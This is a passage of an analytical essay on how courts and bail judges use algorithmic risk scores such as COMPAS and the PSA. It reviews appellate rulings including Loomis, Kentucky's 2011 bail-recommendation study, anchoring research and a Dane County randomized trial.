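Most of the laws that bring scores into sentencing don't specify how far a score may change the sentence. Defendants raised that question on appeal, usually by arguing that a score had denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. An appeal court decides whether the trial judge broke a legal rule. It gives judges wide latitude within the range the law allows, and doesn't replace a sentence just because it would have chosen another. Defendants lost the leading cases, but some of the courts that ruled against them also limited how judges may use scores.

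In *Brooks v. Commonwealth* (2004), one of the earliest cases, Virginia's intermediate appeal court let a sentence stand despite the defendant's objection to a risk assessment. The ruling was unpublished, so it has little force as precedent, and Virginia's judges were free to disregard the tool anyway.

### Indiana separates the length of a sentence from how a person serves it

Indiana's highest court examined the question in much more detail six years later. Anthony Malenchik, who was about 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender, a status that adds years to a sentence. The probation department had assessed him with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a commercial questionnaire that, like COMPAS, covers family, work, friends and attitudes as well as criminal history. His score of 41 put him in the "High Risk/Needs" category. The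 trial judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court acknowledged that the trial judge's remarks could be read two ways because the transcript lacks punctuation at a crucial point. The judge may have said that Malenchik's risk was "quite high according to the LSIR," or that according to the LSI-R there were several things to work on. The first reading would mean he used the score as evidence of danger, and the second that he used it to plan treatment.

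The court upheld the sentence because the judge had given plenty of other reasons, including Malenchik's record, his dishonesty and his probation status at the time. It then ruled that a score is neither an aggravating circumstance (a fact that supports a longer sentence) nor a mitigating one. The officer who fills in the form makes judgments that the judge may not share, such as whether a defendant's family life has "some room for improvement." According to its manual, the tool was also "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty." Judges could still use a score to decide whether to suspend part of a sentence, what probation should involve and which treatment program to choose.

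Within those limits, the court encouraged judges to use the scores, writing that they "may, and if possible should" consider them. It disapproved of an earlier Indiana ruling that had called it an abuse of discretion to rely on scoring models to determine a sentence. Malenchik had also argued that poverty and family trouble should never count against a defendant. The court replied that state law already required presentence reports to inform judges about both. That reply does not answer whether a form should add points for poverty.

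The length of a sentence and the way a person serves it are also harder to separate than the court suggested. If a judge suspends two years of a six-year term because of a risk score, the defendant can expect to spend less time in prison and would probably consider that a shorter sentence.

On the same day, the court decided the case of J.S., a man convicted of child molesting who complained that the judge had not treated his relatively low score as a reason for leniency. According to the extract in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010), the court found no error, because a score can't be a mitigating circumstance except in death penalty and life-without-parole cases, where the law entitles a jury to consider anything in the defendant's favor.

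### A low score and a maximum sentence in Wisconsin

A low COMPAS score for risk of reoffending didn't help Jordan Samsa either. He pleaded no contest to sexually assaulting a 14-year-old girl. The corrections agent who wrote the presentence report recommended five years of probation with a year in jail, and the prosecutor asked for four years in prison and four under supervision. Judge David Miron imposed the maximum, five years in prison and five under supervision.

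Miron said he was "at a loss" to understand the agent's recommendation because the COMPAS chart was full of high ratings. Those ratings came from the needs scales, which cover problems that treatment might address. Samsa's lawyers argued on appeal that "highly probable" on a needs scale means that someone probably needs a program, not that he will probably commit a crime. COMPAS has separate scales for the risk of committing a crime, and Samsa scored low on them.

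The Wisconsin Court of Appeals affirmed the sentence in *State v. Jordan John Samsa* (2014), usually cited as a 2015 case. The court called COMPAS "merely one tool" and said a judge could rely on parts of the assessment and reject others. It thought Samsa was in effect asking for a rule that judges must defer to COMPAS, which it called untenable.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing court didn’t err in its interpretation or application of COMPAS report* (2014) argues that the court answered an argument Samsa never made, because he objected to a misreading of the chart, not to the judge's freedom to disagree with it. The post attributes the result to "almost abjectly deferential" review of sentences. At a later hearing, Miron gave one good reason to discount the low score. The presentence report recommended other tools for predicting sex offenses, and nobody had used them. That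 was a reason to distrust COMPAS, but he had treated its needs scales as evidence that Samsa was dangerous.

A commenter on the post asked whether lawyers should let clients take the assessment if answering honestly about their problems could help send them to prison.

### What Eric Loomis admitted and what the judge said

Eric Loomis raised the issue of due process, which neither Samsa nor the court in Samsa's case had addressed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided Loomis's case on July 13, 2016, and its decision became the best-known ruling on risk scores.

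Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, and they charged him with five counts. He said he had driven it only afterward. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious counts, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in," a Wisconsin procedure that lets the judge consider dropped charges at sentencing. The maximum sentence for the two remaining counts was 17 and a half years.

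COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scores. At the sentencing hearing, Judge Scott Horne told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community." Horne said he was ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. He also treated the shooting charges as a serious aggravating factor because he didn't believe Loomis's account. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

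Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that judges see the COMPAS bar graphs without knowing whether the tool is comparing the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. He said that courts misinform judges by showing them these graphs. Horne denied the request, and the case went to appeal.

### Three due process arguments and the answers to them

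Loomis first argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a confidential report that the defense never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had received the same COMPAS report as the judge. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

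This is a fair answer to a claim that the court had hidden evidence from him, but not to the complaint about the formula, because he still couldn't check its weights. He also couldn't demand the proof of reliability that courts require for scientific evidence at trial, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. The justices reviewed several studies of COMPAS, some favorable and some not, but said they couldn't judge whether the research was reliable.

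His second argument was that a sentence must be individual, while COMPAS describes groups. Thompson compared COMPAS to car insurance, where a company knows which kinds of driver crash more often but not which driver will. The justices agreed that a sentence based mainly on such a score would raise a due process problem. But they held that when a judge has other reasons too, the score helps to individualize the sentence by adding to what she knows.

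The court's main argument in *Loomis* was that judges should have more complete information. In a 2004 decision it had warned trial judges against conclusions about human nature that merely feel right at the moment, and had urged them to find out more about a defendant before sentencing. It now added that officials throughout the system make serious decisions, such as how long to supervise someone, on intuition or habit, without any tested facts. On this view, a judge who is refused the score must rely on an untested guess, and any bias in that guess would be harder to find than bias in a formula.

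Loomis's third argument concerned gender. Because the formula is secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis believed that being male raised his score directly, while the state said the software only compares men with other men. The justices held that either method makes the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women on average, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had cited a 1976 US Supreme Court decision that struck down different drinking ages for men and women despite statistics about their drinking habits. But that case rested on the guarantee of equal protection, a separate constitutional right that Loomis had not invoked, so the Wisconsin ruling leaves open whether COMPAS's use of gender violates that right.

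### What the court allowed, what it prohibited and what it wanted judges to read

The justices then listed three permitted uses of a COMPAS risk score at sentencing and three prohibited ones. Each permitted use has a prohibition close beside it:

| A judge may use the score | A judge may not use the score |
|---|---|
| To divert a low-risk person from prison to another sanction | To determine whether someone goes to prison |
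| To help assess whether the community can safely and effectively supervise someone | As the determinative factor in that assessment |
| To set the terms of supervision and the response to violations | To determine how severe the sentence is |

The two rules in the first row are hard to apply together, because diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether he goes to prison. A judge could reconcile them by using low scores to keep people out of prison and never using high scores to send them there. The second row makes that difficult, because she may use a high score in deciding whether a defendant can be safely supervised in the community, and if she decides he can't, she will normally send him to prison.

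A judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list the limits on its use and carry five warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
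- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Tools also need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

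The court expected these warnings to change. For instance, if the state validated COMPAS on its own population, officials could remove the fourth warning or explain the results. It is unclear whether Wisconsin has since completed such a validation or revised the warnings. The state's draft comparison of norm groups addressed a narrower question, because finding a better norm group doesn't show that the scores predict reoffending in Wisconsin.

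### Considering a score without relying on it

All the participating justices agreed on the result, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS, which means observing it and weighing it with everything else, but may not rely on it, which means depending on it for the sentence. In her view, reliance would violate due process.

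The distinction between weighing a score and relying on it makes sense for a judge who has five reasons for a sentence and would impose the same sentence without any one of them. It fails in a close case. If four reasons leave her undecided between probation and prison and a high score settles it, the sentence depends on the score, even though she only weighed it along with the rest. If judges could never let the score settle a close case, it would be useless in the cases where they most want help, but letting them do so even sometimes is hard to tell apart from permitting reliance.

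Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority opinion but thought the court had not understood what it was approving. At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works, and "few answers were available." Northpointe offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson called that a mistake and wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get." She also cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. She would have required every judge who considers a score to discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. The majority required judges only to explain their other reasons for the sentence, which they can do without knowing anything about the tool.

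### The sentence that would have been the same

Loomis's presentence report already included the most important limit as a warning. Horne had the report when he cited the score as one of his reasons for ruling out probation.

The justices nevertheless found no violation. They noted that Horne knew about the limits because the report stated them, and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight." They relied heavily on his explanation when Loomis challenged the sentence, more than a year after Horne imposed it. Horne said he had used COMPAS to corroborate a view he had already formed, and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it.

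A defendant can hardly ever disprove such a statement. In Wisconsin he has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. His evidence is a transcript in which the judge gave several reasons, and only the judge can report how much each one counted. She may be sincere and still be wrong, since people are often poor at telling what influenced them.

The court's demand for independent reasons does little to help a defendant. COMPAS draws largely on the criminal record, so someone with a high score will usually have a record that could support a severe sentence without the score. Loomis's form, for example, listed 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. A judge who was swayed by the score can meet the requirement by describing the crime and the record, as she would at almost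 any sentencing.

The same overlap means that the score may not have affected the sentence. Horne believed that Loomis had taken part in a shooting, and he knew that Loomis had failed on supervision before. Many judges would have sent him to prison on those grounds. Loomis's lawyer told the justices that he wouldn't be challenging the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The record therefore doesn't establish that an algorithm sent Loomis to prison, though people often cite the case that way.

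The court also gave contrasting reasons for its two main conclusions. It approved COMPAS because the tool gives judges useful information, but it upheld this sentence because the information had made no difference. Both can be true, since a tool may help in general and add nothing in one case. But the justices never had to decide what should happen when a score does change a sentence, which is the situation their prohibitions are meant for.

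### Whether a warning can work

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, criticized the warnings for not telling a judge how much to discount a score. She learns that some studies have "raised questions" about race, but not which studies, what they found or how strong the evidence is. She might ignore a serious flaw, or overreact and disregard a low score that should have helped a defendant. The comment also argued that most judges couldn't work out the right discount even with better warnings, because the method is secret and the statistics are unfamiliar. Abrahamson's account of the oral argument supports this, since even the state's highest court had struggled to understand the tool after full briefing.

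The comment's broadest objection is that a paragraph of cautions can't offset the pressure on judges to use the tools. Chief justices, scholars and the Model Penal Code had endorsed evidence-based sentencing, and some states required the scores, which suggests to judges that the scores are reliable. People also tend to give extra weight to evidence that looks expert and numerical, and to stay close to the first figure they see. The court was relying on judges to correct for bias in the tool, even though the tool was meant to reduce judges' own bias. The comment recommends stronger measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods or restricting their use until researchers know more.

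This account of why the warnings might fail is convincing, but it is a prediction based on general research about how people use numbers. It includes no comparison of Wisconsin sentences before and after the warnings. It also covers what judges would do without a score less fully than the court did. Excluding COMPAS would remove the pressure to follow it, but judges would still rely on their own untested intuition. A public formula would answer the objection about secrecy while keeping the prediction, although judges might find it just as hard to discount.

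Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that the ruling was among the most sophisticated judicial treatments of the tools so far, but he doubted that judges could follow its limits on treating scores as determinative. Other things being equal, he said, a high score would make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, so the limits stood, but they bind only Wisconsin's courts.

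### Iowa's defendants object too late

On December 14, 2018, Iowa's supreme court decided three cases on risk scores but declined to settle the due process question. The lower appeal court had ruled for two of the defendants, Sean Gordon and Montez Guise, because it found no sign that the legislature had authorized judges to use these tools in sentencing. The supreme court set both rulings aside because neither man had made that argument.

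The men did not raise their due process claims until they appealed. Gordon, who had pleaded guilty to sexually abusing a 14-year-old, scored as an average risk on one sex offender tool and a high risk on another. When the judge asked about the report containing both scores, Gordon's lawyer objected to one unrelated recommendation and otherwise accepted the report's use. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court said it could not assess the fairness of the tools "when we do not know anything about the tools." A defendant who wants a ruling has to object at sentencing and put evidence on the record. The third defendant, Buesing, raised the same claim, and the Iowa Supreme Court (2018) relied on *Gordon* to decide it.

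Guise's presentence report gave him even less information to challenge. Its one sentence on the Iowa Risk Revised, the state's general tool, indicated that he needed supervision "at an intensive level." The prosecutor recommended a suspended sentence, but the judge sent him to prison for up to ten years. In the Iowa Supreme Court's *State v. Guise* (2018), Justice Brent Appel agreed that the objection came too late, but he explained why a timely one would be hard to make. Defendants usually see the report only a few days before the hearing. A serious challenge to a tool needs an expert, and a poor defendant needs the court's approval to hire one. This may delay the hearing by weeks, and the defendant may have to spend that time in jail even if he had a good chance of probation. Appel concluded that judges shouldn't use a score if the state won't give defendants an adequate opportunity to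 challenge it.

He also raised a problem specific to Iowa, where a judge may not hold an arrest against a defendant if it led to no conviction. If the tool counts such arrests, they could still influence the judge through the score.

The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) reports that Douglas Berman, a law professor who blogs about sentencing, thought the court had dodged the constitutional issue. The justices had a legitimate reason, since they knew nothing about the tool and a ruling on it would have set a poor precedent. But judges could keep using the scores in the meantime, and people soon took the court's silence for approval. The summary of *Guise* on the legal website Justia says the court held that the score did not violate due process, although the opinion expressly leaves that undecided.

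Within months, the Iowa Supreme Court gave a more limited approval in *State v. Headley* (2019). Here too, the defendant had failed to raise due process in time, but the court did rule on whether the judge had abused his discretion. It held that "on their face" the tools provide pertinent information that a judge may consider. In 2021, the Iowa Court of Appeals treated this as settled. It ruled that a sentence was not illegal, because state law allows the tools as "pertinent information," and again found that the due process claim had come too late.

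Iowa's general rule on improper factors is much stricter than the approach in *Loomis*. As the Iowa Court of Appeals (2020) restated it, a judge who uses any improper consideration, even a secondary one, must resentence the defendant. The judge could not avoid resentencing by saying that she would have imposed the same sentence anyway. The rule has not helped defendants with high scores, because the Iowa courts don't regard a score as improper.

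### Judges who leave the score out

None of these courts reversed a judge for giving a score no weight. Indiana's justices encouraged judges to consider scores and, on the same day, let a judge disregard a score that favored the defendant. Wisconsin's appeal court let Judge Miron reject Samsa's low rating. In West Virginia, where probation officers must run an assessment, a justice wrote in a 2015 concurrence that trial judges have discretion over whether to use it at sentencing.

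The closest case to a reversal for not using a score is *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), from the Iowa Court of Appeals. Sheets, convicted of abusing children, argued that his judge had failed to recognize that he had discretion to consider the risk assessment information in the presentence report. The court upheld the convictions but vacated the sentences and ordered a new sentencing hearing. Sheets alleged a legal mistake, because a judge who wrongly believes that he may not consider something has not exercised his discretion. Judges do not make that mistake if they know they may consider the score but find it unhelpful.

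The result could differ in a state such as Kentucky, where the law requires sentencing judges to consider the assessment. If a judge there refused to, a defendant with a low score might win a new hearing. But the judge would have to have admitted ignoring the score, and at the new hearing she would only have to consider it.

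## Why going against a score can cost a judge more than following it

Much of the pressure on bail judges comes from the way people find out about mistakes, rather than from appeal courts, which have rarely given judges reason to fear ignoring a score. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime, the victim, the police and the local newspaper can all learn who released him. Nobody, including the judge, finds out that a defendant she jailed would have stayed out of trouble and come back to court.

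In August 2018, a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. The man couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay (2025) tells his story in *Who decides?* and points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision, which may push judges to be too harsh.

Judges are aware of the problem. In one southern county, they told Esthappan about a rule named after the local paper, which one judge defined as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow." Some evidence suggests that this fear affects decisions. Albright cites a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest gave them no information about the next defendant, but it may have made both violence and blame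 seem more likely.

### The judge's choice as a rule

Albright expresses the choice as a comparison of two costs to the judge. In a slightly simplified form, she releases a defendant without money bail if:

p × M < q × D

Here p is the probability of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) if she releases him, and M is how much that misconduct would harm her. On the right, q is the probability that he stays in jail if she sets money bail, and D is how much jailing him would harm her. M doesn't appear on the right because if a defendant posts bail and then commits a crime, the judge's decision to be strict seems justified.

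Albright counts only harm to the judge's reputation. D, the harm from detaining someone unnecessarily, is the harder of the two to picture, since few people complain about a detention that nobody can prove was unnecessary. In practice, D might also include the judge's guilt or a call from the sheriff about a crowded jail.

As a made-up example, suppose M is 50, D is 20 and q is one half. The right side then equals 10, so the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 10/50, or 20 percent. Releasing a defendant with a 30 percent risk has an expected loss of 15, which is more than 10, so she sets money bail.

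Suppose the state recommends release for defendants like him. If he is arrested again, the judge can say that she followed the recommendation, and some of the blame goes to the legislature. If this halves M to 25, the expected cost of releasing him falls to 7.5 and she lets him go. A recommendation against release raises M, because she would have to explain why she ignored it if he were arrested again.

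| Recommendation (invented numbers) | Cost to the judge of misconduct after release | Highest risk she will accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20% |
| Release | 25 | 40% |
| Do not release | 100 | 10% |

The judge thinks the defendant's risk is 30 percent in all three rows, so the recommendation changes her decision without changing her prediction. People usually assume that a tool works by giving judges better information. If that were its only effect, a recommendation based on a risk level she already knew would make no difference.

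Anecdotes describe blame shifting away from officials who follow a rule or score and toward those who depart from one. Albright quotes a report that New York judges "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail killed six people, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes how people reacted to a murder in San Francisco after a tool had recommended release. The public held those behind the tool responsible, although the judge was still legally accountable.

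### Kentucky adds a recommendation to levels judges already had

Albright could test the idea in Kentucky because the June 2011 law added its recommendation for low and moderate cases while the questions, points and cut-offs stayed the same. Pretrial officers there used one checklist of 12 questions from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013. A pending case added 7 points, the most of any answer, and a past conviction for felony escape added 3. A total of 0 to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 to 24 was high.

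The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, in only 32 percent. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 rather than below 14.

Albright first compared how decisions changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, who had no new recommendation. The rate went up at every score from 0 to 13, by about 15 percentage points from a base of 60 percent at a score of 0 and by about 10 from a base of 18 percent at a score of 13. She left out charges for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of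 making arrests, because that rule would have changed which defendants came before a judge.

Her other method looks only at defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 had a recommendation for release. The two also differed in other ways. The judge heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and defendants with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law too, so Albright measured the gap in lenient bail at the cut-off in each period and subtracted:

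- before the law, 6.5 percentage points
- after the law, 12.7 percentage points
- difference, 6.2 percentage points

Only 16 percent of defendants who scored 14 points got lenient bail, so a gain of 6.2 percentage points raises the rate for defendants near the cutoff by about 40 percent.

Albright cites similar evidence from immigration detention. A 2024 study by David Hausman found that releases by Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the missing recommendation.

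### Whether a new duty to look explains the rise

Megan Stevenson, who studied the 2011 law before Albright did, reported that many Kentucky judges had not been looking at the risk levels. If she is right, some judges may have started hearing the risk levels in June 2011, at the same time as they started getting a recommendation. Albright describes the levels as a mandatory part of the phone call from then on, although the statute did not require judges to consider them until 2012.

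To measure how much this matters, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. For defendants near that cut-off, being labeled low instead of moderate raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The earlier effect was about 80 percent of the later one. If judges who weren't using the levels before the law would have reacted to them like those who were, then judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases.

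She then assumed that judges had used the levels equally often at the higher cut-off, and subtracted the largest effect that new attention to the levels could have had there. The remaining 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points are attributable to the recommendation itself, a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient bail for defendants near the cut-off. An earlier 2024 version of the study estimated the increase at about 50 percent.

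That range depends heavily on the 80 percent, which comes from less than three months of data before the law. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points is also small enough to be chance. If the true figure were 50 percent, the bottom of the range would be about zero under Albright's equations, so new attention to the levels could account for the whole effect at the cut-off. The bottom of the range is a worst case, because it assumes that the extra felony convictions among defendants with 14 points had no influence on judges. Still, a figure of 50 percent would fit the statement that "many judges did not look".

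A separate check by Albright is more reassuring. It covered people arrested for misdemeanors who had no points, about 7 percent of cases. The share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. A judge could tell that these defendants were low risk without hearing the label, so a new duty to look at the score can hardly explain the rise.

The high-risk group helps rule out some other explanations. If judges had become more lenient that summer, or if jails had run out of beds, some high-risk defendants would probably have benefited too. But this comparison can't rule out a change that affected only people at low or moderate risk, and the most obvious one is the authority of a statute worded as a command. Some judges may have complied because it was the law, without considering how a mistake would look.

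Other judges may have disliked having to give a reason for departing from the recommendation. In the invented example, suppose giving a reason adds 10 to the judge's cost of setting money bail. The right side of the rule goes from 10 to 20, and the highest risk she accepts rises to 40 percent, just as it did when the legislature took half the blame. Albright's data can't distinguish between these two explanations. In the 2024 version, she credited "reputational cover," but in a later abstract she refers more cautiously to a change in "the cost of certain decisions."

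The study is good evidence that a recommendation can change judges' decisions even when they already know the risk level, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason. The recommendation also had a limited effect. After the law took effect, judges still set money bail or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the recommendation was leniency.

### Why Black defendants gained less

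Defendants with the same score received the same recommendation, but white defendants benefited more from it. In the 2024 version of her study, Albright found that the rate of lenient bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants at low or moderate risk, and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had received lenient bail at about the same rate before the law, but afterward the rate for white defendants was about 10 points higher.

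Most of the gap came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently. Once Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the gap shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants changed their decisions less. A share 10 percentage points higher went with a response about 4 points smaller. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a few the share is above 30 percent.

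Albright suggests that judges, who are elected, expect a recommendation to protect them less from criticism in racially mixed places. This fits the cost model, but she had no direct measure of how protected judges felt. She checked other explanations, including the judge's race and experience, whether the judge had faced an opponent in 2010, and how often released defendants had been rearrested. The link with the share of Black defendants remained after these checks but lost statistical significance when she accounted for whether the county was rural, so something else about urban courts might explain part of it. In either case, Black defendants benefited less from the law, even though it treated defendants with the same score the same way.

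### Anchoring and deference to numbers

A score might also influence a judge who has no fear of criticism, through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a German experiment published in 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues had legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three gave about five.

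Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, which found that miscalculated sentencing guideline recommendations, whether too high or too low, also affected real sentences. This isn't necessarily anchoring, since a judge who trusts the guidelines and doesn't notice the error would also be influenced by it.

The Kentucky data show a gap of 9.9 points between low- and moderate-risk defendants near the cut-off, even though the defendants were very alike. Judges could have produced this gap without deferring blindly to the label. A judge who is told only "moderate" can't know that the defendant missed "low" by a single point, so it's reasonable for her to treat him as an average moderate case.

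Most experiments that isolate the effect of a risk score have used lay people. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that algorithmic advice has only a modest effect on people's predictions in lab studies. In a 2019 experiment by the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw the advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still much less accurately than the algorithm. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants. But according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), the lay people in Green and Chen's experiments were more willing to raise their estimate of risk in response to the tool if the defendant was Black.

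In later work, again with lay people, Green and Chen found that seeing a score changed participants' predictions and also led them to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, such as the harm of jailing someone. A judge who reacted this way would behave as if M had grown relative to D, and would release fewer people at the same level of risk.

These participants had no voters or newspapers to worry about, so fear of blame can't explain their reactions. But they also lacked a judge's experience, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. An experiment by the psychologist Jennifer Skeem and colleagues came closer to a courtroom by using judges, though the cases were hypothetical. Risk information made those judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. Neither anchoring nor fear of blame predicts that difference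 by itself, which suggests that judges interpret a score in light of what they already think about the person.

Anchoring on the score can't explain the change in Kentucky in June 2011 among judges who already knew the levels, but the recommendation itself could have been an anchor. A judge with a few minutes on the phone may start from the suggested "release without money bail" and look for a reason to depart from it. Albright's study has no test that separates this effect from a change in the consequences a judge expects from each decision.

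### Judges who cite the score when it helps

Judges describe having more freedom than either theory suggests. In a 2019 national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, summarized by Esthappan, 63 percent of judges always or often agreed with the risk scores, but 79 percent always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. Some judges seem to act in line with a tool they don't fully agree with. The cost model would predict this, but a judge who doubts the score may also reach the same decision for other reasons.

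DeMichele's team then interviewed judges, who said they valued the scores but doubted their accuracy, so they used them case by case. In what the team called the intuitive-override model, a judge's own sense of a case can displace the score. Judges who work this way don't think they are anchored to the score, but interviews can't establish whether they are right.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and gave them pseudonyms. Several relied on the score most when they knew little about a case. Judge Brown found it most helpful when he had run into court without reading the file. Judge Williams paid attention only to very high or very low scores, because she learned little from a middling one. Judge Miller recommended following the tool when it supported release on recognizance, reasoning that its data were more accurate than a judge's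 gut. But Miller also compared it to a self-driving car in which the driver should keep both hands on the wheel.

The same judge could reject both high and low scores. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score who was accused of a felony involving an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition. Garcia interrupted his public defender, who was citing the score as a reason to release him.

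Judges also chose when to mention the score in public. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a statistically validated assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes used a score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do," such as releasing a defendant the victim wanted locked up. His use of the score is close to the blame-sharing in Albright's model.

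Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to make punitive decisions look legitimate. The interviews support the broader claim that judges cite scores selectively, but Hall's example and Garcia's crack case both favored the defendant. The study did not measure how often judges cited scores to justify leniency or severity, or whether citing them changed who was released.

In Esthappan's account, the judges risked public anger if they released someone against a score and he was arrested again, but they faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant loses the protection of following the score, but she hardly needs it because he can't commit a crime in the community while in jail. This suggests that a score restrains judges mainly when it is high. Judges in Santa Cruz County agreed with recommendations to detain far more often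 than with recommendations to release, which fits this pattern, but they may have thought defendants were more dangerous than the tool's scores indicated.

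## What bail judges do with the score

Researchers often measure how judges use a risk score by counting how many of the judges' decisions match the tool's recommendations. This count can't show that the tool influenced the judges, because they might have made the same decisions without it.

### Agreement and influence

Suppose a tool recommends release for 70 percent of defendants. A judge who releases everybody agrees with it 70 percent of the time, even if she never reads a score. To measure influence, a researcher also needs to know what judges decide when they don't have the score. Three invented courts show how much this matters:

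| Invented court | Agreement without the score | Agreement with the score | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | None |
| B | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| C | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The tool made no net difference in court A. It changed as many decisions in court C as in court B, even though judges in court C rejected most of its recommendations. In the middle column of results alone, which covers judges who had the score, the tool appears to matter equally in courts A and B and least in court C.

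The net change in the agreement rate is also only the minimum share of decisions that the score changed. If judges who see the score change ten decisions to follow the recommendation and ten to go against it, the agreement rate stays the same.

### The randomized trial in Dane County

To find out what judges do without a score, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, designed with Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab. In a randomly chosen half of first appearances, the court commissioner (the judicial officer who decides bail there) and the lawyers on both sides received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. In the other half, nobody in the courtroom had them. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results to the county after a two-year follow-up, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of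 the PSA-DMF*.

The commissioner's main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying. The most recent published analysis, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The researchers could calculate the recommendation in every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts:

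| Recommendation and decision | Hearings without the score | Hearings with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and given | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended and set | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 | 162 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

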